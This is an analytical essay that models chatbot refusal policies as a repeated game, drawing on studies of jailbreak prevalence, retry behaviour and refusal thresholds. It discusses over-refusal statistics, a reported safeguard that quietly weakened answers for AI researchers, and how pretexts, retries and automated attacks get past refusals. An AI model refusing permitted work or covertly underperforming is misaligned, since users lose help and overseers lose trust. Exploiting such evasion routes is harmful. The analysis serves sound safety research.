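# Chatbot Safety Policy as a Repeated Game with Users Who Probe Its Limits

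## Chatbot refusals and the game-theory terms used here

A chatbot's refusal policy is the rule that determines whether a request, given its context and history, gets an answer, a partial answer or a refusal. The chatbot's provider, the company that runs it, sets this policy, mostly to keep people from getting help with things like weapons, malicious software or violence. After a refusal, some users reword the request or work up to it gradually, others give a reason for asking, and a few open a new account. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to analyze this exchange.

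Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and the chatbot declines, saying it doesn't help people get past locks. She writes back that the cabinet is her own, that she lost the key when she moved house, and that she would rather not drill it. She added these facts because of the refusal. She learned from it that the bare question was not enough, and she could guess from its wording what was missing. A thief could have typed the same second message for the same reason.

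The requests that reach a provider depend partly on its own policy. If the chatbot had answered the first time, the woman with the cabinet would not have sent a second message, and if it had given a different reason for declining, she would have changed something else. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the same point about hostile conversations, where each reply shapes what the attacker can usefully try next. A provider that tests its policy only on a fixed list of first requests learns little about how the policy will handle follow-ups. Boundary probing means sending varied or repeated requests to find out what a policy lets through. The woman would probably not use that term, but her two messages look like a small instance of it from the provider's side.

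### Where a refusal comes from

Chatbots learn to refuse requests during training. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual methods: fine-tuning the model on examples of refusals, using human ratings of its answers to push it towards the preferred ones, and training it against a written set of principles. The report treats it as an open question whether such training can be made reliably robust. Training also doesn't produce a rule for every possible wording of a request. The provider knows roughly which requests it wanted the model to refuse, but has to test the model to find out which ones it does refuse. This is one purpose of red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it.

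Providers run classifiers alongside the trained model. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that score text for signs of forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the versions that the AI company Anthropic has used. An input classifier examines only the user's message, and an output classifier examines only the reply. An exchange classifier first checks the message, then checks the reply in batches as the model produces it, taking the message into account, so it can block an answer partway through. Checking everything this carefully takes a lot of computing, so Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a lighter classifier and pass only the suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that needs more computing. The user may never notice that the first classifier flagged an exchange.

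Someone also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model the company released that June, describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when that model's biology classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead. In the game-theory models, this fallback is a kind of partial answer.

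The slowest layer acts on accounts rather than single messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, including patterns over time, and may ban the user. An account's history can also affect what the model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to its Astra model for accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model declines a wider range of requests about computer security. The definition of a refusal policy therefore has to include history, because the same model can respond differently to the same message from two users.

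Users can also get different results because they bought, or qualified for, different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents the two as one model with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Only the safeguards differ, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. A provider can therefore change much of its refusal policy without retraining the model.

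Most refusals are visible, and the woman's second message depended on that, but a refusal can also be hidden. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports on a safeguard in Fable 5 that would have made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Hidden safeguards change the game considerably, because a user who receives a quietly weakened answer has no clear refusal to respond to.

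### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

Over-refusal, one of two ways a refusal policy can go wrong, means refusing a request that deserved an answer. Anthropic's June 2026 document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 defines it as refusing to respond to benign prompts. It overlaps with what engineers call a false positive, which is a mistake by the classifier. However, a block inside the safety margin may be what the provider intended and still be an over-refusal from the point of view of the person who wanted help with a harmless task. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and narrowed the block two months later.

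The opposite failure is an answer that the provider wanted to withhold. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such an answer. Sources differ on whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues apply the word to prompting strategies that aim to get around safeguards, while Anthropic's post on redeploying Fable 5 uses it for techniques that do get around them. The narrower sense is more useful here because separating attempts from successes makes it possible to calculate a success rate.

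Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. One may unlock only a single answer that sat in the safety margin and was harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak is one approach that works across many forbidden requests, and Cunningham and colleagues require it to work consistently on a majority of the target questions in a given domain. Assuming that the policy was meant to help people into their own cabinets, the woman's second message, if it succeeds, corrects an over-refusal and is not a jailbreak. If the thief had sent the same message, the reply would have been the same, but the provider would have wanted a different result. Most of the difficulty in what follows arises because users with different intentions can send the same message.

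### The terms the models need

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, review 24 articles that model defenders and attackers, and describe the standard games. They assume that the defender sets up its protections before the attacker arrives and cannot see whom it is dealing with, which fits chatbots fairly well. They also assume that everyone calculates rationally, which is less plausible for ordinary users, many of whom may accept a refusal and leave.

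The players are those who make choices in the game, here the provider and a user. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. The woman gains if she gets into her cabinet, and the provider gains a satisfied customer. If a thief gets the same instructions, the thief gains and the provider loses. The results depend heavily on the payoffs chosen. Han and Zhu give the defender −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for everything else, so a chatbot that refuses every request gets the best possible score. A model can account for over-refusal only if over-refusal lowers the provider's payoff. Much of the harm from a bad answer also falls on third parties, who are not players. That harm affects the provider's payoff only to the extent that the provider cares about them or expects to be held responsible.

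A player's type is private information about that player that affects the payoffs. Pawlick and colleagues use two types, benign and malicious. For chatbots, the types differ in what the user would do with the answer, such as open her own cabinet or somebody else's. This is a simplification, because a bored teenager who only wants to see what the chatbot will refuse fits neither type well. The prior belief is the probability that the provider assigns to each type before it reads anything. For example, the provider might assume that 999 of every 1,000 people who ask about locks want to open their own lock.

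A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It can still leave players worse off than they would be under other strategies. Suppose the provider refuses every question about locks, and users, knowing this, stop asking. No user gains by asking, and the provider loses nothing by refusing questions nobody asks, so neither has a reason to change strategy. Yet both would be better off if a user with a legitimate question asked it and got an answer.

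A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and players need one when no fixed choice is stable. If a provider has enough staff to review only some of its flagged conversations and always picks the ones about weapons, people planning fraud will soon learn that theirs aren't reviewed. If it picks at random instead, any flagged conversation might be reviewed, whatever its topic.

Commitment means fixing a policy in advance so that users respond to it, instead of deciding afresh each time. The leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, models this. The leader moves first, and the follower sees the move and picks the best response. The leader foresees that response and chooses its move accordingly. If BR(*a*) is the user's best response to policy *a*, the provider, as leader, picks the *a* that maximises its payoff U(*a*, BR(*a*)).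 For a provider that decides case by case, answering the woman after her fourth rewording may well be the best choice, because by then she looks like an honest person at the end of her patience. But if users can foresee this, thieves will reword four times too. A provider that has committed itself to ignoring mere persistence avoids this problem, but it sometimes turns away honest and patient users.

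Real providers commit to a policy only loosely. A trained model and its classifiers stay fixed between updates, but updates can come quickly. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 three weeks after the model's release. The user also has to infer the policy from refusals by probing, whereas the follower in the textbook game can read it.

In a signalling game, the side with the private information moves first, and its action may reveal its type. The woman's remark that she owns the cabinet is a signal. The provider then revises its prior belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs how likely each type was to send that message. If only benign users ever wrote such a thing, the provider would know she was benign, and the equilibrium would be called separating. If both types write it equally often, the provider learns nothing and keeps its prior belief, which is called a pooling equilibrium.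 Pawlick and colleagues also allow for cases in between, where the message is partly revealing. They require that in equilibrium each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and that those beliefs are consistent with what the other side actually does.

Screening reverses the order. The side without the information moves first and offers options designed so that different types choose differently. A provider might offer general advice on locks to anybody and detailed instructions to those who first prove that they are locksmiths. The provider hopes that only real locksmiths will take the trouble. Vetted access to a product like Mythos 5.1 works partly by screening and partly by checking credentials, which differs from screening because it can catch a liar who was willing to apply.

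In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can base their choices on what happened before. A provider plays a repeated game with a user if it answers her more cautiously on Tuesday because of what she tried on Monday. How much this matters to her depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a benefit of 1 received one round later. A benefit of 1 in every round, from now on, forever, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 but only 2 when δ is 0.5. Someone who relies on a chatbot for work every day has a high δ and would lose a lot by losing the account, while someone who plans to disappear after getting one answer has a δ close to zero.

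### What is unusual about this game

In the simplest repeated game, the same two players play every round. Here, one provider deals with very many users who come and go, and it applies the same policy to nearly all of them. An exception that seems kind to the woman with the cabinet is therefore available to anyone who can write the same message. The provider has to judge a reply as a rule for everyone who might send that message, most of whom it will never be able to tell apart.

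Users can also start again by opening a new conversation in which the refusal never happened. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes an Anthropic test that allows a similar restart. An automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and may rewind to an earlier point to try something else. Whether a restart gives the user a fresh start with the provider depends on linkage, the provider's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI's safety post supports linkage on the grounds that a message that seems harmless by itself can look worse as part of a pattern across conversations. Without linkage, the provider would treat one user's ten rounds as first rounds with ten different users.

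Copies of a chatbot behave alike because they have the same weights, whereas bank clerks differ in temperament and attention, so a story that fools one may fail with the next. Apart from some randomness in how the chatbot words its replies and any special treatment of an account, what works in one conversation will tend to work in others. One user's discovery is therefore useful to all users. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks accordingly rates a technique as more severe if it is already widely known. The similarity also helps the provider, which can correct all the copies at once.

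Finally, a provider cannot take back an answer. After a wrongful refusal, the woman loses some time and the provider can correct the mistake at her next attempt, but a thief who has received instructions keeps them, whatever the provider learns afterwards. Later account reviews can limit what the same person gets next, and an exchange classifier can cut a reply short, but neither removes what the user has already seen. The usual way to keep players honest in a repeated game is to threaten them with the loss of future gains, which has little effect on a user who needed only one answer and already has it.

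## Who probes chatbot limits, and how often

A provider needs some basis for assuming that 999 of every 1,000 people asking about locks want to open their own. Providers have the best evidence, the full histories of their accounts, but publish little of it. Outside researchers rely on surveys, interviews and public collections of conversations, mostly from 2023 and 2024. From these they can estimate fairly well how often people push against a refusal, but they can learn almost nothing about how many of those people mean harm.

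### Jailbreak attempts in public conversations

The largest count comes from Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets:

| Dataset | Where the conversations came from | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A public website for trying out chatbots | 1,000,000 |
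| WildChat | People who got free access to OpenAI's models and let researchers publish their chats | 990,372 |
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users chose to share | 90,665 |
| GRT2 | A red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2024 | 72,050 |
| OASST2 | An open project that collected conversations from volunteers | 65,143 |
| GRT1 | The same event in 2023 | 6,399 |

Software scored each side's text for toxicity, roughly how abusive, obscene or threatening it is, and Creo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. In 73,941 conversations (3.3%), only the user's text was toxic, and they labelled these unsuccessful jailbreaks. In another 36,288 (1.6%), the reply was toxic too, and they labelled these successful. They called the remaining 2,114,400 normal.

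Creo and colleagues label about one conversation in twenty as containing a jailbreak attempt, and a third of those attempts as successful. The labels depend on vocabulary, which is a poor guide to what the user wanted. A polite question about how to open a filing cabinet is labeled normal whether it comes from a thief or the cabinet's owner. Someone who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to reply to it may be counted as a failed jailbreaker. A polite request that draws a toxic reply is also labeled normal, although Creo and colleagues define jailbreaking as any conversation that produces harmful content. They reasonably left intent out because it is hard to measure in real conversations, but as a result their 5% figure doesn't estimate the share of malicious users or the share of people who probe.

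The people in these datasets are also unusual. WildChat has many more power users than a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). In *JailbreakHunter*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) expect more jailbreak attempts on anonymous public sites than on commercial ones, though they give no figures. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that many WildChat prompts follow identical templates for jobs such as translation, as if a program had sent them. Enthusiasts probably raise the measured rate and templates probably lower it, so the true rate for an ordinary chatbot could be above or below 5%.

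### The claim that there is no arms race

Creo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary chat. They applied 12 measures to a sample of 103,981 conversations, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text. They used Cliff's delta to compare two groups. If X is a random value from one group and Y from the other, then δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y). It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher.

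The mean delta over 36 comparisons was 0.016, close to zero, the value at which neither group tends to have higher values. The mean slightly understates the differences between the groups because positive and negative deltas cancel out, but only three of the 36 deltas were larger than 0.15 in size. The largest was 0.20, for length. A random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

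Only WildChat covers a long enough period to show change. The toxicity and complexity of its users' messages stayed about the same from month to month. The replies became less toxic in June 2023 (δ = −0.217) and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this to updates to OpenAI's models. They conclude that users have reached the limits of human ingenuity while defences keep improving, so there is no escalating arms race.

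The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim, that ordinary users of one free website in 2023 and 2024 did not write noticeably more elaborate messages after the models became stricter. The broad version is harder to support. Measures of vocabulary and compression would not detect a better pretext, since a false claim to be a locksmith is no more complex than a true one. The comparison group also includes users who were probing limits. When Creo and colleagues read a sample of the ShareGPT and DEF CON conversations, they found many users testing what the system could do, probably in preparation for a later attempt, and conversations like these mostly count as normal.

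The most skilled attackers may be missing from the data. Jin and colleagues note that malicious users often keep a working jailbreak to themselves, and they have little reason to donate their chats to research. A ceiling on human ingenuity also does not apply to automated attackers, such as the one Anthropic used to test Fable 5.1. Creo and colleagues themselves warn that researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks, which laypeople might then copy.

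For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models and discussed it openly. Developers kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next, and the interviewees borrowed ideas from each other on Twitter, Reddit and Discord. That sounds rather like an arms race between developers and a small group of users. If a few people invent techniques and many others reuse them, most of the attempts in a large log will be copies, and the average complexity of those attempts will be a poor guide to what the inventors are doing.

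*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and grouped successive versions of the same request. In 83% of the groups that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first jailbreak prompt was the opening message, so most of these users seem to have arrived with a technique ready. The figure is probably too high, though, because the grouping relies on shared wording. A user who answered a refusal with a very differently worded jailbreak would start a new group and be counted as having opened with one.

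### What people do after a refusal

Rewording by itself is ordinary behaviour. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% of conversations included at least one follow-up prompt. Participants rated only 30% of these conversations as failures, though that was higher than the 12% for conversations without follow-ups.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in chatbots' replies to estimate how a refusal affects what users do next. The same model sometimes refuses a message and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the difference in users' behavior afterward is mostly due to the refusal. The analysis covered 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, using conversations whose first message had at least a slight sign of risky content. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send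 another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

Users seldom continued a conversation after a refusal. Kireyev counted another user message in 3,046 of 22,242 refused conversations, or about 14%. An AI judge classified 58% of the follow-ups that contained text as repeating or rewording the refused request, and another 20% as escalating with tactics typical of jailbreaks. After an answered request, the share using such tactics was 6.5%. So at most about 8% of all refused conversations led to a plain retry and about 3% to an escalation.

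But many of those who left the conversation had not given up. Deshmukh and colleagues found that when WildChat users revised a story request, the closest earlier version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Kireyev's method counts such a user as gone. In the story data, models refused 23% of sensitive requests (sexually explicit or similar) and 1.9% of the rest. After a sensitive request was refused, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours. After one was answered, the figure was 8%, because people also resend a request to get a second version of a story. So roughly half of the resending after refusals would probably have happened anyway.

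These unchanged retries got past the refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. Among people who retried in both new and existing conversations, 28% of attempts worked in a new conversation and 7% in the existing one. One group of GPT-3.5 users in Kireyev's data seems to have learned that retrying takes little effort. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 41% contained no text and only made the model produce another reply. A provider that looks only at first refusals will therefore overestimate how much its policy withholds.

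A provider also cannot tell from its own logs whether a user accepted a refusal or took the question to a competitor. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who turned to chatbots for mental-health support, found both responses. Some participants decided in hindsight that the chatbot had been right to stop them. Others abandoned the system, and one went from ChatGPT to Gemini after several refusals. Although they were seeking support, the participants who left would have looked to the provider exactly like attackers it had deterred.

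### Why people probe

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) gives the best estimate of how many people have ever tried to get around a refusal. In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of those who answered a question about refusals, 58% said a chatbot had never refused them a task. Those who remembered a refusal were asked whether they had ever tried to get the refused output anyway. Of the 338 who answered, 231 had, which is about two thirds of that group and a little over a quarter of the regular users surveyed.

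A quarter of users can have tried this even if it occurs in only 5% of conversations, because someone who has had several hundred conversations counts among the 231 after a single attempt. The survey question is also broad. The woman with the filing cabinet would have to answer yes, as would a respondent who explained, "I knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly", and another who wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing. Grosse and Ebert call all of this jailbreaking, but they doubt that the word fits most of it and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead.

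Respondents could choose from three reasons for trying. Of these, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 did it for entertainment, and 120 wanted specific information, with around a hundred people giving more than one reason. "To do harm" was not an option, and few would have chosen it. The information seekers therefore include both people the chatbot had wrongly refused and people it was right to refuse, in unknown proportions.

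The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were far more committed. They included a game designer, several research scientists and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and most of them attacked models in their own time. Their main motives were curiosity and fun. Many also worried about what the technology might do if nobody tested it in public, and some hoped for a job or online attention. Most estimated that a single attack took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. All said they meant no harm, as one would expect from a study that recruited people through public discussions of their attacks.

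In the simplest version of the game, a user gains from the answer and loses a little with each attempt. Someone who probes for fun gains from the attempt itself and may discard the answer. Making attempts harder would deter a person who needs a quick answer for work, but a hobbyist might enjoy the difficulty.

How a user probes is not a reliable sign of whether they are malicious. Kireyev's judge could distinguish plain rewording from jailbreak tactics, and the users who reword probably include more people whose harmless requests the model wrongly refused. But a novelist may copy a jailbreak from a forum because nothing else has worked, and a patient criminal may only reword requests. Neither Kireyev nor Deshmukh and colleagues could check what users did with the answers.

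### Which quantities are measured and which are guesses

Studies of the research websites of 2023 to 2025 have measured several inputs to the game-theory models: how often a model refuses, how many users retry, and how often an unchanged retry succeeds. Kireyev, for example, counted refusals in 4.2% of GPT-4o's replies and 1.9% of the newer GPT-4.1-mini's in WildChat's general traffic. None of these figures comes from a chatbot with the classifiers and fallback models that providers used in 2026, so they may be badly out of date, especially the success rate of retries.

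We have only a rough range for the effort an attempt takes, based on people who enjoyed the work and were attacking the models of 2022. Skill is even less certain. Respondents who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried to get around a refusal, but self-rated knowledge did not predict this in Grosse and Ebert's regression. The discount factor, which governs how much a user fears losing an account, is a guess. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, which should make an account more valuable to a typical user. This trend does not show how much an account matters to users who plan to leave after one answer.

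The share of malicious users is also a guess, and it cannbe worked out from ban counts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The 2026 total also includes bans for breaching the terms of service and for use from unsupported regions. It can count one person many times, and it leaves out attackers who were not detected. More users and better detection would both raise the total even if people behaved no worse.

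Small differences in this guess matter a great deal because these services have so many users. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If one in a million of them wanted help with something seriously harmful, that would be about 1,000 people. At one in ten thousand, it would be about 100,000. The surveys and logs are compatible with either rate.

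## Deciding a single request when intent is unknown

The simplest version of the game has one message and one reply. The provider receives a text, knows nothing about the sender, and either answers or refuses. Let q be the share of people sending that text who are malicious. Answering a malicious user causes harm H, and refusing a benign user deprives that user of benefit B. The other two outcomes are what the provider wants, so they count as zero loss.

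Answering therefore costs qH per request on average, and refusing costs (1 − q)B. The provider should refuse when qH > (1 − q)B, which rearranges to:

q > B/(B + H)

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If B is 1 and H is 10,000, so that one harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. If H is 10, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

If one in every 1,000 people who ask the question about locks is a thief, and helping a thief causes a loss of 10, the average loss is 0.01 from answering and 0.999 from refusing. The provider should therefore answer. If the same share of malicious people sent a question with an H of 10,000, the average loss from answering would be 10, and the provider should refuse even though 999 of every 1,000 senders would be harmless.

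The share q is specific to each text and can differ greatly from the share of malicious people among all users. Suppose 1,000 malicious people send a text with an H of 10,000. Answering them all does 10 million in harm. If ten million benign people send the same text, refusing them all also does 10 million in harm, and the provider is exactly at the threshold. With only one million benign senders, it should refuse. A dangerous question that many people have a good reason to ask can therefore be safer to answer than an equally dangerous one that hardly anybody asks.

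Providers can only guess at q, but for mild requests this hardly matters. A guess of one malicious sender in a million and a guess of one in ten thousand are both far below the threshold of 1 in 11. But when H is 10,000, the provider should answer under the first guess and, by a narrow margin, refuse under the second. A provider that finds both guesses equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 20,000, because the expected loss rises linearly with q. Nearly all of that average comes from the more pessimistic guess.

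### Harm compared with what the user could do anyway

H should include only the harm that the answer adds. If a malicious user would succeed with probability p₀ without the answer and p₁ with it, and success does damage D, then H = (p₁ − p₀)D. If D is a million, an answer that raises the chance of success by one percentage point has an H of 10,000. If the same information is in any library, the answer might raise the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and H falls to 10.

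*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) builds its measure of harm from the same two parts, the added likelihood of success and the damage if the attack succeeds. For texts that could help with several different attacks, it suggests taking either the average harm or the worst case. For example, if a text could serve ten equally likely attacks, nine with an H of 10 and one with an H of 10,000, the average is 1,009 and the worst case is 10,000. Using the worst case makes the threshold about ten times lower.

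When information is easy to find elsewhere, a chatbot's answer adds less risk, but it also adds less benefit for benign users, so B falls too. If risk and benefit fall in the same proportion, the threshold stays where it was. People often defend an answer by pointing out that the information is already on the internet. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article from an AI security company, makes a careful version of this argument, rating the added risk from basic security techniques, roughly those in an undergraduate degree, as low because they are easily available. The argument works best when searching is a nuisance for an honest user but no real obstacle to a determined attacker.

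"Elsewhere" also includes other chatbots, so H depends on what competitors do. Suppose two providers' models are the only sources of some dangerous instructions. A provider adds almost no harm by answering if the other already answers, but adds all of it if the other refuses. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both answer and one where both refuse. Providers that calculate their added harm correctly can still end up both answering, which is the worse outcome.

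The same request can also have a higher H when the model is more capable, because the answer is more useful. In September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as the first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A request to look for such flaws therefore has a higher H when sent to Astra than to an older chatbot. It also has a higher B, because the people who defend those systems want the same help.

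### Published rules that treat replies as policies

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to treat each reply as a policy. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and consider which response would be best for all of them. By this reasoning, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because they can do little harm or their benefits are large.

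Refusing a request because one sender in a million is malicious makes sense only if H is at least about a million times B, while answering when most senders are malicious makes sense only if B is larger than H.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, weighs similar considerations in a different form. Its listed aims included making models useful, preventing serious harm "to users or others", and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". The last aim can push a provider to refuse even when an answer adds no harm to users or others. For example, a chatbot that repeats instructions from a public website may still embarrass the company if someone shares a screenshot.

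OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He notes that the five values often conflict, so the document is necessarily about trade-offs, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. If he is right, that is a serious weakness, because an example with q far above or below the threshold does little to show a model where the threshold is.

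### Partial answers

The provider can also give part of an answer, or a safer one. OpenAI's August 2025 post *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives. A reply could explain the general principles without giving the figures, and that might be enough for a school project.

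Suppose a partial answer keeps a share s of the benefit to benign users and a share t of the harm that malicious users could do with a full answer. Its average cost is qtH + (1 − q)(1 − s)B. Comparing this with the costs of the other two actions gives a range in which the partial answer is best:

(1 − s)/(1 − t) × B/H < q/(1 − q) < s/t × B/H

The range exists only if s is greater than t, so a partial answer is worth considering only if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. If the honest user and the bomb-maker both need the same number, leaving it out hurts them equally, and the provider must either answer in full or refuse.

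With s = 0.6, t = 0.1 and B = 1, the best action depends on q as follows:

| Best action | H = 10 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | q below 4.3% | q below about 1 in 22,500 |
| Partial answer | q from 4.3% to 37.5% | q from about 1 in 22,500 to 1 in 1,670 |
| Refusal | q above 37.5% | q above about 1 in 1,670 |

Partial answers are most useful near the old threshold. In the earlier case with 1,000 malicious and ten million benign senders, answering causes 10 million in harm, and refusing loses 10 million in benefit. The partial answer causes 1 million in harm and loses 4 million in benefit, a total of 5 million, which is half the loss from either answering or refusing.

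The value of 0.6 for s comes from an experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each one eight short exchanges with chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions were neutral, and the researchers assigned the motives. For example, a participant who asked how to make fire without matches might be assigned the motive of going camping or of destroying evidence of a crime. For half the participants, the chatbot fully answered the benign requests and refused the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse.

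Each participant saw four kinds of refusal. A direct refusal simply declined, an explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. The fourth kind, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, was a deliberately vague reply that never mentioned holding anything back. The table gives the change in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with a full answer:

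| Kind of refusal | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

The vague reply reduced satisfaction about 40% as much as a direct refusal did, while redirection and explanation reduced it about 80% as much. The assigned motive explained only 2.3% of the variation in how helpful people found a reply and almost none of the variation in satisfaction.

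These numbers are a generous estimate of s because they measure satisfaction rather than benefit. A camper might be content with a vague reply about lighting a fire, then find it useless when they try to act on it. Participants also rated the vague reply as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, apparently without noticing that it was the only one of the four designed to conceal that it was a refusal.

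The experiment gives no estimate of t. The questions were mild (one asked about the benefits of a balanced diet), and the researchers screened out harmful replies. Participants were also playing a role and could not write back, so the experiment is a fair test of the one-shot game but provides little evidence about what happens after a refusal.

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that the models gave vague replies of this kind less often than other refusals. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked such replies last. OpenAI had meanwhile begun to train for something similar. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, describes how the company first trained a model to reason about its written policies, then rewarded helpful replies and penalised unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. The company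 also rewarded indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative.

OpenAI reports that this method made replies safer for dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful uses), made the remaining failures less severe, and made the models considerably more helpful. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with the older o3, and the two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave similar results.

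The method still relies on a guess about the user's intent, although OpenAI presents it as a shift from judging intent to judging the safety of the output. If a fraction q of users are malicious, the reply with the lowest average loss is the one that maximises benefit minus q/(1 − q) times harm. The weight that training puts on severity takes the place of q/(1 − q), so a fixed weight implies a fixed guess about how many users are malicious.

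A more cautious option is to keep refusing but make the refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing in place and adjusts the model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives. If the alternatives are harmless, t is zero, and in the one-shot game such a reply beats a bare refusal whenever it helps benign users at all.

### Judging content instead of stated intent

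Linder and colleagues propose that providers decide cybersecurity requests by their technical content and ignore what users say about their purpose. They tested two requests that differed only in their introductions. Both were for the same actions, which included collecting stored passwords from a company's cloud account and erasing the activity logs. Three leading models refused one request and carried out the other.

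Under their proposal, both versions would get the same ratings on five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of a whole attack the model would carry out.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm could follow if the user meant harm.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the reply would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the reply could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often honest people make such a request.

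Security experts judged the password request's contribution meaningful, its risk moderate, and its complexity low to moderate. They thought the request had limited defensive benefit and that legitimate users would rarely make it.

The first three ratings help to estimate H, and the last two help to estimate the total benefit to honest users. Complexity affects both estimates, since an expert reply adds more to what novice attackers and novice defenders can do. The frequency rating also helps to estimate q. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests to make a program start automatically, one for Windows computers and one for a type of network device. Three existing attack classifications put both requests in the same category. But Windows administrators do this quite often, while people who manage the network device seldom do, so a refusal is easier to justify for the network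 device.

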